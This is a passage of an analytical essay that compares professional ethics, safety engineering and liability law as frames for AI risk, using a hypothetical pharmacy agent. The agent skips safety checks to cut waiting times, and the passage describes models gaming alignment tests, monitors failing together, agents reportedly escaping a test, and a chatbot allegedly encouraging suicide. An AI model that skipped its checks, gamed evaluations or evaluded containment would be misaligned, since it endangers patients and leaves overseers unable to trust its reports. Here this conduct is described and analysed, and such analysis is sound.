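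Everyone then considered eleven dilemmas about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. Most were adapted from questions programmers had posted online. For each, participants could choose one of two actions or say they were unsure. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers counted only students who had opened the code or spent at least thirty seconds on the page that linked to it.

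One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen case. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 said they would write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it. Among students, none of the 19 who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The students who mentioned the scandal may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that news stories work better than codes of ethics, but it is a reason to try teaching with news stories.

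The experiment is weaker evidence against professional ethics than it looks. With about fifty people in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared one appeal to ethics with another. Participants described what they would do, not what they had done. Most importantly, McNamara and colleagues tested only the effect of reading a code. No participant could lose a licence for a wrong answer, whereas Sharma's proposal depends on a body that enforces the code. The results do count against the idea that a company can change how its programmers behave just by publishing principles.

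A second objection is that codes address individuals, while firms make the decisions. An engineer doesn't set the release date, and if she refuses to meet it, her manager can give the work to someone else. Two rules in the engineers' code address this. The first forbids an engineer to use a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts. The second allows one engineer to sign for a whole project, provided that those who prepared each part have signed for it. A company that adopted the second rule could no longer say that no one was responsible for a model because many people had contributed to it. But signatures work for bridges because building authorities won't accept unsigned plans. An AI company can do without the signature unless someone refuses to accept unsigned models.

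### The user's duty to exercise judgment

The language of professional ethics can also be applied to the people who use AI. Gareth Davies, a lawyer who manages legal and commercial risk for an Australian air traffic management programme, thinks the word "alignment" encourages them to neglect their duties. Davies (2026) argues in *The AI Alignment Trap* that people who talk about aligning a tool assume the risk lies inside it, and that users stop checking the tool's output when a supplier presents it as safe and validated. "We don't try to align law libraries", he writes. If a junior lawyer copies a precedent without understanding it, Davies places the failure with the lawyer rather than the library.

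Davies thinks developers have a duty to build tools that make uncertainty visible, present counter-arguments and prompt people to think before they act. But he says only people can really close the gap between a tool's output and good judgment, by learning when to trust the tool and when to ask for help.

Davies's main evidence is that lawyers have given courts precedents invented by AI systems. The lawyers clearly failed in a professional duty, but he doesn't show that anyone had told them the system was aligned, and fluent prose may have been enough to mislead them. He also says that people become less vigilant as a tool becomes more reliable. If so, this would also happen with a tool that its supplier called "certified" or didn't label at all. His argument is about reassurance in general, including the word "aligned".

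Sharma cites research that gives Davies some support. People trust an AI system more when they have been led to believe that it is caring, so a flattering description can matter. But she also cites a study in which physicians kept following an AI system's advice after learning that it was wrong. Physicians have all the training and duties Davies could want, so a sense of professional duty is not a complete defence.

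The comparison with a library fails for agents, because a library doesn't do anything until somebody reads a book. A lawyer can read a draft before filing it, but the pharmacy's agent approves prescriptions without showing them to anyone first. Suppose the pharmacist rechecks one approval in fifty, chosen at random. The agent skipped 40 checks in the year's 20,000 approvals, so she has only about a 55 percent chance of finding even one. To find them all, she would have to redo the agent's work or have software that lists every approval without a recorded check. Davies would presumably welcome such software, but then the software, rather than the pharmacist, would be closing much of the gap.

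### A model that behaves like a professional

Anthropic applies professional language to the model itself. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the company asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, and then to adjust for the ways it differs from a human. Good conduct includes doing careful work that nobody will check, admitting mistakes, and saying when a plan looks wrong while respecting others' right to decide. Claude may also decline to take part in something it judges seriously wrong.

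Here professional conduct is the target of alignment, so the two vocabularies can be used together. This target is useful because it covers cases that nobody wrote a rule for. An agent that has to shorten a queue and also run a check may find no instruction about which comes first, but any good pharmacist would know that the check does.

However, the model lacks the institutions that surround a human professional. A doctor's standards come partly from outside the hospital that employs her, but Anthropic writes Claude's standards, trains Claude to meet them, judges whether it does, hears complaints about it and sells the result.

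The differences are clearest when an employer is in the wrong. The engineers' code requires an engineer to notify an outside authority if her employer overrules her and lives are at risk. Claude shares the professional's duty to refuse, but not her duty to warn the public. At least for now, Anthropic asks Claude to all but rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, because it doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough yet and society has no established way of handling such reports. These reasons are sensible, since a model that talks to millions of people would make many false accusations even if it were rarely mistaken.

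Exclusion from a profession protects the public by removing a dangerous practitioner and frightening others. A company can remove a dangerous model, though it decides for itself when to do so. It is much less clear that a model has anything to fear from removal, or that anyone should want it to. A patient also can't bring a model before a tribunal. She needs a person or a company to complain about, and a pharmacy that thinks of its agent as a good professional may forget to appoint one. Davies sensibly warns developers, "don't call the architecture virtuous," though he wants them to build good habits of decision into a system.

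### Who owed what in the pharmacy

In the pharmacy example, the parties have different duties and face different penalties for neglecting them. The engineer's duties below come from NSPE's code, which would bind her only if she had chosen to accept it.

| Party | Duty | What refusal would have looked like | Professional penalty for not refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist in charge | To let no medicine go out unchecked, whatever the manager wants | Barring the agent from approving repeats until software blocked unchecked ones, and going to the regulator if the manager overruled her | Loss of her licence |
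| The supplier's engineer | To put patients' safety before the release date | Declining to approve the agent for sale until somebody had tested it with a long queue | None |
| The manager, if not a pharmacist | No professional duty, only those of any employee or citizen | Asking the pharmacist before telling the agent to cut waiting times | None |
| The agent | None, though its developer could train it to act as if it had one | Leaving the batch unapproved and alerting the pharmacist | None |

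The pharmacist has the clearest duty even though she did the least. She can't excuse herself by saying she never saw the batch, because supervising whatever approves prescriptions in her pharmacy is part of her job. If she had read the log before handing out the tablets, she would have found the missing checks in time. She might say in her defence that the supplier told her the agent was aligned. That would reduce her blame if she had asked what the claim meant and received a false answer, but not if she had never asked.

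NSPE's code forbids engineers to make statements that omit a material fact. The supplier's statement, "The agent ran the check in all 500 of our tests", is true, but it omits the fact that none of the tests involved a queue. An engineer who knew that and let the sales staff use the figure would have breached the code, even if the agent had never skipped a check.

The two women also face opposite incentives. The pharmacist risks her licence if she goes along with an unsafe practice, whereas the engineer has no licence to lose and risks her job only if she refuses. Sharma essentially proposes to put the engineer in the pharmacist's position.

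### Dissent without a professional body

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research might soon become automated and progress so quickly that people could no longer understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

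A user of the code-sharing site GitHub copied the list of signatories that day, and it had 1,134 entries, nearly half of them from Anthropic (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). A week later the total had passed 1,300, according to a statement from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). By one rough count, the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's.

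The dissent was unusual because many of the bosses agreed with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it. The individual comments are more like an engineer's warning about public safety. A Google employee worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. A manager at Anthropic called the industry's course "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

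Under the engineers' code, people who believe this should tell the authorities, as the signatories did. The code also requires an engineer to withdraw if her employer insists on plans that fall below the applicable standards. The statement doesn't commit anyone to withdraw, but AI has no such standards. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement too mild. In comments reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, he remarked that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would destroy civilisation, it would close immediately. But somebody has the authority to close a bridge, and the signatories were asking the government to prepare the means to do something similar for AI.

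Many of the signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone, which gave them a reason to stay at work. One Anthropic employee wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." If a careful engineer resigns, her employer may replace her with a less careful one, and a rival may overtake the company anyway. But staff have also asked for refusals that their employers could make alone. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes nearly a thousand employees urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI.

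A professional body might have helped by receiving warnings in confidence, since 267 of the people on the first day's list, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. It might also have imposed the same rule on every member, so that no company gained by ignoring it. But an American body could not bind engineers in China, and several signatories feared Chinese competition. An agreement among its members to work more slowly might also be illegal, as NSPE's attempt to restrain competition in the name of safety was. The signatories probably chose the right institution when they wrote to a government.

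### When nobody knows how to do the job properly

Professional ethics works best when people know how to do a job properly and the question is whether they did. The pharmacist knew how to check a prescription, and the COVID developers could have looked up how to test a diagnostic tool. But a conscientious, licensed engineer with a brave employer and unlimited time may still not know how to make an advanced model behave well. A Google employee who signed the July statement said that developers can test a system's behaviour today, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

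A code of ethics cannot supply the missing knowledge, so the technical problem still needs a name, and "alignment" is the current one. The engineers' code does, however, forbid an engineer to take on work outside her competence or to sign plans on a subject she is not competent in. If nobody is competent to say that a model is safe, a strict reading of the rule would forbid anyone to sign for it.

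Few AI companies could accept that reading, because they would have to stop building their most advanced models. A milder version would let engineers build and study such models but not vouch for them. An engineer who couldn't predict how a model would behave under pressure would have to say so to anyone planning to rely on it. The pharmacy's supplier could have met that standard by adding one sentence to its sales brochure saying that nobody had tested the agent on a busy afternoon.

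## The language of safety engineering

A warning in a sales brochure is one of the weakest protections a safety engineer can choose, because it works only if somebody reads it and acts on it. Safety engineers would rather set up a pharmacy so that an unchecked prescription can't reach a patient, even if nobody has read the warning. Their vocabulary is suited to preventing harm in this way, and they mostly leave the question of who is to blame to others.

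### Hazards, barriers and tolerable risk

In the pharmacy, the *hazard* is an approval that nobody has checked. Most unchecked approvals hurt no one, because most patients aren't taking anything that reacts badly with their usual tablets. *Risk* depends on severity as well as likelihood, so a rare fatal bleed may matter more than a spelling mistake on every tenth label. An engineer who hears only that the agent skips 0.2 percent of its checks therefore doesn't yet know the risk.

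A *barrier* is anything that stands between a hazard and the harm. Preventive barriers stop the dangerous event, and protective barriers limit the damage if it happens. For example, software that blocks any approval without a recorded check is preventive, while a card telling patients on blood thinners to ring about unusual bruising is protective. Engineers prefer to remove the hazard altogether where they can, for instance by not letting the agent handle blood thinners.

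Barriers rarely reduce a risk to zero, so somebody has to decide on the *tolerable risk*, the amount people will accept in return for the benefit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, has suggested that industry should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. Below about one in a million, it regards the risk as broadly acceptable. In between, a firm must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. An engineer can calculate whether a pharmacy meets such a limit, but she has no special authority to set it, just as an alignment researcher has no special authority to decide whose values a model should follow.

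Engineers set out their reasoning in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". The case starts with a claim, such as that the agent will cause no more than one serious injury in ten years at this pharmacy. The engineer breaks this into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. One might be that the blocking software works, supported by a record of attempts to get round it. Another might be that the pharmacy's records list every medicine a patient takes. A sceptic who knew that hospitals often forget to send their prescriptions on could challenge that specific claim. A case applies only to the context it was written for, so a hospital ward would need a different one from a high-street pharmacy.

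A safety case can include the claim "the agent is aligned", but only as one step, which needs its own evidence. This partly answers what Krueger calls the assurance problem, but some vagueness remains. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which proposes such cases for the most advanced systems, treats "safe enough" as interchangeable with posing no "unacceptable risk". Until somebody says how much risk is unacceptable, neither phrase is more precise than "aligned".

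### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for decades that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and the organisation that runs it. Her best-known case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between 1985 and 1987, some of whom died. Leveson and Clark Turner investigated and reported that an older model, the Therac-20, had one of the same software faults. The fault had blown fuses in the Therac-20 but injured nobody, because that machine had separate protective circuits. The manufacturer had left these circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

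The code in both machines departed from what its programmers intended, so the word "misalignment" would fit both equally well, although only one of them killed people. Leveson and Turner also described problems beyond the code. The Therac-25 displayed cryptic error messages so often that operators got used to pressing a key to carry on, and the manufacturer assured hospitals that an overdose was impossible.

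Roel Dobbe, who trained as a control engineer and teaches at Delft University of Technology, applies Leveson's lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). One lesson is that reliable components don't guarantee a safe system, so designers should look for hazards in the system as a whole. Großmann's argument that aligned systems can do harm together is similar. Another lesson is that operators' errors are products of their environment. Leveson also warns that systems tend to drift towards greater risk. After a year without incidents, a pharmacy may give the agent more prescriptions and cut the hours of the pharmacist who reads its log. Patients would then be in more danger, even though the agent would be as aligned as before.

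Dobbe uses the word "align" himself, in advising designers to "align mental models across design, operation and affected stakeholders". He wants people's beliefs about the system to match. In the pharmacy, the manager may believe that the agent never skips a check, while the supplier believes that a pharmacist looks at every approval. The patient could then get the wrong tablets even if both are sensible people.

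### Borrowed words

Critics who know this tradition complain that AI safety researchers adopted the engineers' words but left out much of their meaning. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Dobbe and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies how to audit AI systems, re-examined the 2016 paper that illustrated accidents with a robot and a vase. That paper defines an accident as a situation in which a designer had a task in mind, but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". Raji and Dobbe compared three of the paper's problems with real cases and found that its vocabulary captured some of what had gone wrong. They also found that explaining how AI systems and their safeguards fail in practice requires looking at the people and institutions around them.

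It is also odd that the definition makes an accident depend on what somebody expected. If one of the supplier's testers had warned that the agent skipped checks when it was busy, and the supplier had sold it anyway, the patient's bleed would no longer be unexpected and so would no longer count as an accident. A safety engineer would see the same hazard either way, and would consider the failure to control it worse because of the warning.

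Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, extends the criticism to the first *International AI Safety Report*. He objects to its largely technical framing of the problem and wants researchers to include social and organisational factors in their analysis from the start.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reports a more exact criticism from Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who worked at the security firm Trail of Bits. She considers measurements of value alignment subjective at best, and thinks the field confuses safety properties with system requirements. A requirement describes what a product should do, such as process a repeat prescription within ten minutes, while a safety property describes what must never happen, such as tablets leaving the pharmacy without a check. An agent can meet every requirement its supplier wrote down and still kill somebody if nobody specified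 the right safety property. Alignment with a developer's intentions is closer to meeting requirements, so calling it "safety" assumes that what the developer intended was safe.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes borrowing the operational design domain from self-driving cars. This is a definition of the conditions in which a system should work. A car's might be dry roads in daylight. A pharmacy agent's might be a queue of no more than twenty prescriptions, and the supplier would have to decide what happens when the queue is longer. Trail of Bits' *ToB NTIA Comments*, a submission to an American government agency, similarly argues that where there are no legal standards, accountability practices are useful only for assessing "already specified claims" to which developers can be held. Specifying such conditions or claims is harder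 for a general-purpose chatbot, since its main selling point is that customers can use it for almost anything.

The critics are right about the words, but a wider definition of the system includes things a supplier can't control, such as how each pharmacy that buys its agent is organised. The supplier can test how the agent performs on a busy afternoon. Someone who specialises in such tests isn't ignoring the rest of the system, just as an engineer who specialises in brakes isn't ignoring drunk driving.

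### Ten million actions a day

The word "aligned" contributes little to an estimate of risk. Suppose a company's agent takes 10 million actions a day for all its customers, and 99.9 percent of those actions are on target.

| Step | Share of the previous row | Actions per day |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | – | 10,000,000 |
| Actions that are off target | 0.1 percent | 10,000 |
| Off-target actions that could cause harm | 1 percent | 100 |
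| Harmful actions that get past the barriers | 1 percent | 1 |

An agent that takes one harmful action a day takes 365 a year, though most people would call it very well aligned. Making the agent ten times more accurate would reduce the rate to one harmful action every ten days. So would barriers that let through a tenth as many harmful actions, or restrictions on the agent's access so that only a tenth as many of its mistakes could hurt anyone. The company might be able to cut the agent off from a payment system in an afternoon, but nobody knows how to raise its accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

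The table also leaves out the harm an agent does while on target. If one in a million of its 9,990,000 on-target actions hurts somebody because a person chose the target badly, that adds about ten harmful actions a day. If the barriers detect only departures from the target, they will stop none of these, and the agent's aligned actions will do ten times as much damage as its misaligned ones.

Before discussing whether the agent was safe, an engineer would want answers to several questions:

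- How bad is the worst thing a single action can do, and can anyone undo it?
- How many people does the agent affect, and are some of them much more exposed than others?
- On what kind of work did somebody measure the 99.9 percent?
- Which harmful actions does each barrier miss, and do the barriers miss the same ones?
- How much harm has somebody decided to tolerate, and did the people at risk have a say?

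Severity alone could reverse the verdict, because 365 deaths a year would be a national scandal, but nobody would close a service over 365 badly worded emails.

The engineer would also ask how anyone knew the figures. If the agent makes no mistakes in about 3,000 independent trials that resemble real work, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 0.1 percent. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one action in 10 million ends in harm, the company would need about 30 million actions with no harm. The agent takes that many actions in three days of normal work, but it is a very large number to test before release.

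### When the arithmetic misleads

Multiplying the percentages makes sense only if the barriers fail independently of one another. Suppose the barriers are two monitors that each catch 90 percent of harmful actions. If their failures are unrelated, only 1 percent of harmful actions get past both, as in the table. If both miss exactly the same actions, 10 percent get through, and the agent causes harm ten times a day. This could easily happen if the company built both monitors from the same language model.

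Engineers have long known about common-cause failures. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators at once. A flaw in a widely used AI model could have a similar effect, because every copy would share it. An average of one harmful action a day could then mean 365 in one afternoon and none during the rest of the year.

It is much less common for a component to behave differently because somebody is testing it. A valve doesn't, and Volkswagen's diesel cars did so only because people had programmed them to. An AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in March that such awareness might weaken Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether companies' training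 has simply taught models to game alignment tests. If it has, the 99.9 percent describes the agent's conduct during tests and may be a poor guide to its conduct at work.

The figure for the barriers has the same weakness, because the company measured it on accidental mistakes. An agent that was trying to get past the barriers and found a gap could send all 100 of the day's harmful actions through it.

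Alignment researchers think a system's aims need separate study because two agents can have identical test records for different reasons. One may aim to follow the rules, while the other has learned to follow them when it detects a test. The record is a good guide to how the first agent will behave in a new situation but is almost useless for predicting the second, and more tests of the same kind won't tell them apart. To do that, researchers need evidence about how training shaped the model or what happens inside it.

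The distinction also explains how Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, could call most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) and still say he was very worried about future ones. If alignment meant only a low failure rate, the good record of current models would be more reassuring.

Leveson would not defend the multiplication either. Another lesson on Dobbe's list is that probabilistic methods don't guarantee safety, as the Therac-25 shows. After one of the early overdoses, the manufacturer changed a switch and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, but more overdoses followed. Leveson and the alignment researchers therefore agree that the calculation isn't enough, but differ over whether to look next at the organisation or inside the model.

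Engineers can sometimes keep a system safe without knowing a component's aims. The managers of a nuclear plant assume that any employee might be a saboteur, so they don't let anyone into the most sensitive areas alone, a rule they can enforce without knowing anyone's intentions. That approach works well for an AI model as long as its developers can keep it contained, but customers buy agents to act in the world.

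### Whether "safe" asks for too little

Khlaaf thinks alignment falls short of safety, but one alignment researcher has argued on a discussion forum that safety is not a sufficient goal. In the researcher's view, people can already build AI systems that won't destroy the world, and the hard part is building one that is also powerful enough to protect humanity from more dangerous systems. The researcher adds that ordinary engineers don't treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else, and that the aim should be an excellent long-term future, which requires avoiding mass slaughter.

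The same researcher would call an advanced AI system "safe" if deploying it carried no more than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people. The researcher chose this threshold in the belief that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from almost certain catastrophe down to even odds, and that further improvement would then be fairly easy. The threshold is very high by engineers' standards. With about eight billion people alive, a system at the threshold would expose the average person to at least a 1 in 16 chance of death, roughly 600 times the British regulator's annual limit.

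The argument doesn't apply to the engineers' idea of safety, since a tolerable risk is one that people accept in return for some benefit. Engineers wouldn't consider a bridge a success if it was safe only because nobody could cross it.

### Alignment as one step in a safety case

AI companies now use both languages in the same documents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

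OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed in November, makes alignment one of four layers of protection. The others are sandboxing, which limits the files, tools and networks a model can reach; safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions; and monitoring. OpenAI had tightened its requirements after its models broke out of a test in July. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so at that stage it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. It gives alignment more weight once employees use a model for real work, and more still once the public does. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

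Some of the safeguards are classic engineering. OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds from a central control system, and the output also stops if that system fails, much as a lift's brakes clamp on when the power goes. But the safety layers depend on the model more than a lift's brakes depend on the lift. 日本時事新聞 notes, for example, that a model which writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one which doesn't, so OpenAI also evaluates how easy each model is to monitor. A model in a sandbox is also of little use to customers. As people give it more real work, fewer barriers separate it from the world, and more of the safety argument has to rest on how the model behaves.

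Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, looks more like a complete safety case. Its section on misalignment rests on eight main claims. Some are about the models, including the claim that they are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Others are about barriers, and Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would avert a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. Because Anthropic has so little confidence in the barriers, its case depends mostly on the claim about the models.

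Anthropic supports that claim with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. Each alone makes hidden misalignment of this kind only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several modest pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion, but, as with the two monitors, only if they don't share a flaw. One possible shared flaw, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that its models may recognise tests more often than its staff believe.

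Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing.

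In an engineer's terms, the machine was safe because it was still too weak to do much damage. A safety case that depends on weakness no longer holds once the machine gets stronger, which may happen soon. Anthropic gave METR much fuller access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low for Anthropic's models of 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

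Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that outsiders can verify documents like these, because the companies' claims are too general to prove or disprove. She would rather have investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Nuclear engineers can put failure rates for pumps and valves into a safety case because they have decades of records. A safety case for a powerful AI model lacks its most important figure, because there is no agreed way to measure whether the model might try to escape human control.

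## Legal liability for a misaligned system

A court deciding who must pay the pharmacy's patient needs to find out what the supplier and the pharmacy did and whether that caused her bleed. It doesn't need to know whether any model might try to escape human control. The agent's misalignment may help to prove part of her case, but it doesn't by itself entitle her to compensation.

### Negligence, defects and strict liability

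Someone who sues for *negligence* has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The defendant must have owed her a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. The breach must have caused her harm, so she loses if the harm would have happened anyway. The harm must also be of a kind that courts compensate, such as an injury.

*Product liability* concerns defects in the thing sold. An item has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's design, as a cracked bottle does. A product has a design defect if its design makes every item needlessly dangerous. Many American courts expect the claimant to identify a *reasonable alternative design*, a safer version that the maker could have sold without spoiling the product or making it far more expensive. A product is also defective if its maker failed to warn of a danger that users couldn't be expected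 to notice.

*Strict liability*, which Choi recommends for AI developers for now, doesn't depend on carelessness. The usual example is a firm that blasts rock with explosives, which is liable for the damage even if it was careful. Product liability is strict in this sense for manufacturing defects, so even the most careful bottler has to pay for harm caused by a cracked bottle. For designs and warnings, it is often strict mainly in name, because courts ask what alternatives were reasonable or what dangers the maker could have known about, which is close to asking whether the maker took care.

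### What "the agent was misaligned" would prove

Suppose the patient's lawyer shows that the agent was supposed to check every prescription and that the log records no check on hers.

| Claim | What she must show | What the misalignment contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the pharmacy | The pharmacy took too little care, and this caused the bleed | Little, since the pharmacy didn't train the agent | Whether a reasonable pharmacy would have read the log or blocked unchecked approvals |
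| Negligence by the supplier | The supplier trained or tested the agent carelessly, and this caused the bleed | A reason to examine the training and the tests | Whether a careful supplier would have tested the agent with a queue |
| Manufacturing defect | The pharmacy's copy departed from the supplier's design | Possibly a great deal, if the court treats the target as the design | Whether a fault that every copy shares can count |
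| Design defect | A reasonable alternative design would have prevented the bleed | Some evidence that the design was dangerous | What the alternative was |
| Failure to warn | The supplier knew or could have known of the danger and kept quiet | Proof of knowledge, if somebody had reported the problem before the sale | Whether a warning would have changed what the pharmacy did |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The agent's approval caused the bleed | Nothing | Whether the law treats such agents like explosives |

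In law, misalignment most closely resembles a manufacturing defect, because both are judged by comparing a product with what its maker intended. A manufacturing defect would also be the patient's easiest claim, since the supplier couldn't defend itself by showing that it had been careful. But the supplier would reply that the pharmacy's copy is identical to every other copy, so any fault lies in the design. A court could reasonably decide either way, because a trained model's design, unlike a bottle's, isn't set out in a drawing. It might be the behaviour the developers wanted or the model that training produced, and misalignment is a difference between the two.

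If the patient has to challenge the design, software that blocks unchecked approvals would be enough as her alternative design. She wouldn't need to know how to train a better model or solve alignment. The same claim might succeed even if the agent was perfectly aligned with its user. If the manager had told the agent to skip the check and it had obeyed, the patient could argue that no careful designer would let a manager switch off that check.

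Her claim can fail on causation even when the misalignment is undisputed. If the agent skipped the check but the pharmacy's records also omitted her antibiotic, the check would have found nothing and she would have had the same bleed. She would have to sue over the records instead.

### A word that can help either side

A supplier might use the word to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the accident, because nobody programmed the agent to skip checks and nobody can yet predict everything a trained model will do. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because courts generally require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about. Skipped checks are a foreseeable kind of failure in an agent told to cut waiting times.

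The supplier could also argue that the problem was beyond the state of the art. In California, a maker must warn of dangers that were known or knowable given the science of the time. European product law has long had a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale, although countries can restrict it. But a supplier that says everyone in the field knows alignment is unreliable also admits that it knew. It may escape blame for failing to solve the problem, but it will have to explain why it didn't warn the pharmacy.

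The parents of Adam Raine are using OpenAI's own publications in this way. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson and colleagues, 2025) accuses OpenAI of negligence, defective design and failure to warn. It relies partly on the GPT-5 system card, in which OpenAI reported its tests of GPT-5 and of GPT-4o, the older model Raine had used. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5 percent in longer conversations. The family infers that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although it had built the model for long conversations. If so, OpenAI's tests left out normal working conditions, as the pharmacy supplier's did.

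On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The family's lawyers treat this as an admission that OpenAI knew its safeguards could fail. But elsewhere in the same complaint they call talk of degradation "a distraction". They say the real problem is that OpenAI deliberately removed a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss suicide, and that Raine's death "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case". The family wants to use OpenAI's reports as proof that it knew of the risk, but has good reason to reject the idea that the system went wrong by itself.

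It is hard to say whether ChatGPT was misaligned in these conversations, even if every allegation is true. By February 2025, OpenAI's written instructions for its models were that ChatGPT must not "encourage or enable self-harm" and should never "change or quit the conversation" when a user raised mental health. A model that kept talking until it encouraged a suicidal user would have followed the second instruction and broken the first. The claim of defective design doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT was misaligned. The family points to an alternative, a flat refusal, which OpenAI had used for years and, they say, still used for requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

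OpenAI denies that it is to blame, and its reported defence relies on misuse, not on any claim that the model was misaligned. According to ThePrint, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, complained that OpenAI had accused Raine of violating its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI has argued about foreseeability in another case, but there the argument concerns a user's plans. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that a woman alleges ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and that OpenAI replies it couldn't have known what the gunman intended.

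One judge has already accepted that a company's research can help show what it knew. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that Google's employees had studied the dangers of the model from which the app was developed. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, held that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective.

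Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting another company's wrong, a claim that requires proof of actual knowledge. A careless failure to know isn't enough, so a company that had never studied its models would have been safer. This gives companies a reason to investigate misalignment less, or at least to record less of what they find. The incentive is weaker in ordinary claims for negligence or failure to warn, where courts also consider what a company should have known.

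### Slee's "New Box"

Tom Slee, a critic of the technology industry, worries instead that the word could help companies avoid the old doctrines altogether. In *The Alignment Mistake* (Slee, 2025), he starts from a talk by the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who described law as putting things in boxes. Faced with a houseboat, lawyers can argue over whether it is a house or a boat, create a new box for houseboats, or redesign all the boxes. In Slee's retelling, Brennan-Marquez said that technology companies always ask for a new box and that this is nearly always a bad idea. A self-driving car, for example, can go into the existing box for negligence or the one for strict liability. A new box would also discard centuries of precedent.

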